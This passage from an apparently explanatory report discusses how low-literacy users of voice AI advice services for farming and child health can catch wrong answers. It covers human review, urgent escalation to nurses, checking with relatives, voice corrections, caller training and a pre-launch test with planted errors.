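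The trial does not show what share of the errors the officers caught. They made substantive changes to 19 of 135 drafts, and 16 of those changes concerned which pesticide to use or how much. Li and colleagues counted the other 116 drafts as correct because the officers had accepted them, so any error an officer missed was recorded as correct. To measure how many errors officers catch, researchers would have to plant known errors in the drafts. The officers support an average of nearly 1,500 farmers each, and like the radiologists in Dratsch's study, they see the machine's suggestion before they decide.

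An error that one officer misses could also reach many farms, because Pezego stores approved recommendations and reuses them for similar reports. This makes the service faster, and it happened for about 60% of 1,240 simulated reports.

An imperfect check may be better than what farmers did before. When pests attacked, two-thirds had bought sprays from a shop without advice. Farmers could also wait for an answer. Most officers said that before the app they usually took between two hours and a day to reply, which is too slow for a child who has stopped drinking.

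### Handing urgent cases to a person

Pezego has a button for phoning the officer, and 34 of the 36 farmers found it helpful for urgent problems. The button helps with these only when the farmer recognises that a problem is urgent. Software could flag urgent calls, as it flags messages in Kenya's PROMPTS, but only if it recognised the caller's words correctly.

A phone line for sick children could instead ask every caller a few fixed questions about danger signs, such as "Can he drink? Press 1 for yes, 2 for no." Three questions would take about 15 seconds. Farmers in Gujarat completed more tasks with keys than with speech, and the software doesn't have to transcribe a keypress. If a caller reported any danger sign, the line would transfer the call to a nurse, whatever the language model would have answered.

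The service needs a plan for when no nurse is free, because a promise of help could keep the mother waiting at home. ASHABot's nurse-midwives took more than two days on average to answer the questions it passed to them. A clinician-approved recording could tell her to take the child to hospital now, and the nurse could ring back at the service's expense.

### Checking with other people

Playing the call on loudspeaker is free and lets relatives or neighbours hear the exact words. This helps if one of them knows something the caller doesn't and is willing to speak up. In interviews for *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), Nigerians said that correcting older people or those of higher status went against their culture. A young wife who hears a mistake that her mother-in-law has missed may keep quiet. Loudspeaker is also unsuitable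 for private questions, such as those about contraception.

A service could send the answer to the mother's phone as a voice message, so that someone who wasn't there, such as a health worker, could judge what the assistant said instead of what she remembered. The recording should start with the date and her question, because other people may later hear it without knowing that it was about a two-year-old. Software might help listeners judge the answer. Hartwig, Sandler and Reuter (2024) built a program that extracts 35 features from voice messages to help people assess their credibility.

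Speech can also help correct false beliefs. The 2020 report on messaging apps includes an experiment with mobile internet users in India and Pakistan. Participants saw a false story that fit their political views and rated how much they believed it. They then received a correction as text, an image or a voice message, imagined that it came from someone they knew, and rated the story again. Voice messages interested them more and reduced their belief in the story more than text or images did.

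Sundar and colleagues found that Indian participants rated false stories about equally believable in audio and text, so the advantage may be specific to corrections. The researchers suggest that people are used to voice messages and find them easy to listen to while doing other things. Most participants lived in cities, and in India 80% had a qualification beyond high school. All the corrections were true, so the experiment did not test whether a false voice message would be as effective at changing a true belief.

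A service that discovers it has given callers a wrong dose should consider phoning them with a correction. People were more willing to pass on a correction from a close friend or relative than from an acquaintance, if they believed it. Callers might therefore be more likely to pass on a correction in a local ASHA's voice than one in the assistant's.

### Training callers

Markus and colleagues tested two online lessons of about 25 minutes each on how voice assistants persuade. The first, taken by 36 students, explained why people treat talking machines as human. The second, taken by 34 students, covered persuasive design and ways to resist it, with practice on example cases. The students answered the same questions before and after.

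| Average rating (1 to 5) | First lesson, before and after | Second lesson, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in voice assistants with private information | 2.29, 1.96 | 2.35, 1.92 |
| Belief that they can recognise persuasion | 3.31, 3.08 | 3.00, 3.44 |
| Belief that they can resist it | 3.31, 3.19 | 3.29, 3.29 |

Trust fell after both lessons, but only the second, which taught students what to look for, made them significantly more confident of spotting persuasion. Neither made them feel better able to resist it. There was no comparison group, and students who had just been taught about the dangers of voice assistants may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. Nobody observed whether the students behaved differently afterwards.

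ASHABot's users heard in training that it could be wrong, but they checked its answers less over time. Hundreds of good answers can weaken the effect of a warning given in a lesson. Callers might learn more from practice calls in which the assistant gives a wrong answer and a trainer then shows them how to catch it. Groups could do this at a village meeting, free to callers and without any reading, and a service could repeat it every few months.

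### A test to run before launch

A service could compare these designs by testing them with its own callers, using invented cases so that no child is at risk. The test could run as follows.

1. Recruit people like those who will use the service, and ask each to read a sentence from a card. Record schooling, experience with phones and knowledge of the topic separately.
2. Play each person 12 short problems in their own language, and ask what they would do before they hear any advice.
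3. Give right answers to eight of the problems, wrong answers to three and an incomplete answer to one. Take the errors from the assistant's own mistakes, and try them out first. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, 6 of 21 people spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error. If nobody can spot an error, it cannot show which design works better.
4. Assign people at random to the assistant or to another form of the same advice. Those who read can get it as text, and those who don't can hear it from a local person. A further group should get no machine advice but be free to ask a relative.
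5. Record what people do. They can measure a dose of coloured water into a cup, or choose between staying at home and setting out for the clinic. Give them a working replay key and a nurse's number, and log who uses them.
6. Record what they say next. *Safety Nudges* (2026) offers a scheme for sorting users' next messages, with separate labels for challenging an answer, asking for evidence and changing the subject.
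7. Calculate over-reliance, under-reliance and d′ for readers and non-readers separately, and count the danger signs that people missed when the assistant left them out.

Ratings of suspicion would be a poor substitute for the fifth step. Zheng and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had noticed each planted mistake. People accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they had noticed the mistake, 90% when they had only suspected a problem, and 92% when they had noticed nothing.

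The test would need about 80 people in each group to detect a difference between people following 55% and 40% of wrong answers, allowing for similarities among one person's three decisions. Splitting readers and non-readers between two forms of delivery makes four groups, or 320 people, plus those who get no machine advice. The service would need about twice as many people to detect whether speech misleads non-readers more than readers by the same 15 points.

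The service should set its pass mark before it sees the test results, including a limit on how many test participants may choose to keep a child with a danger sign at home. Any nurses or officers who review answers should also take a version of the test, with errors planted in the drafts they check.
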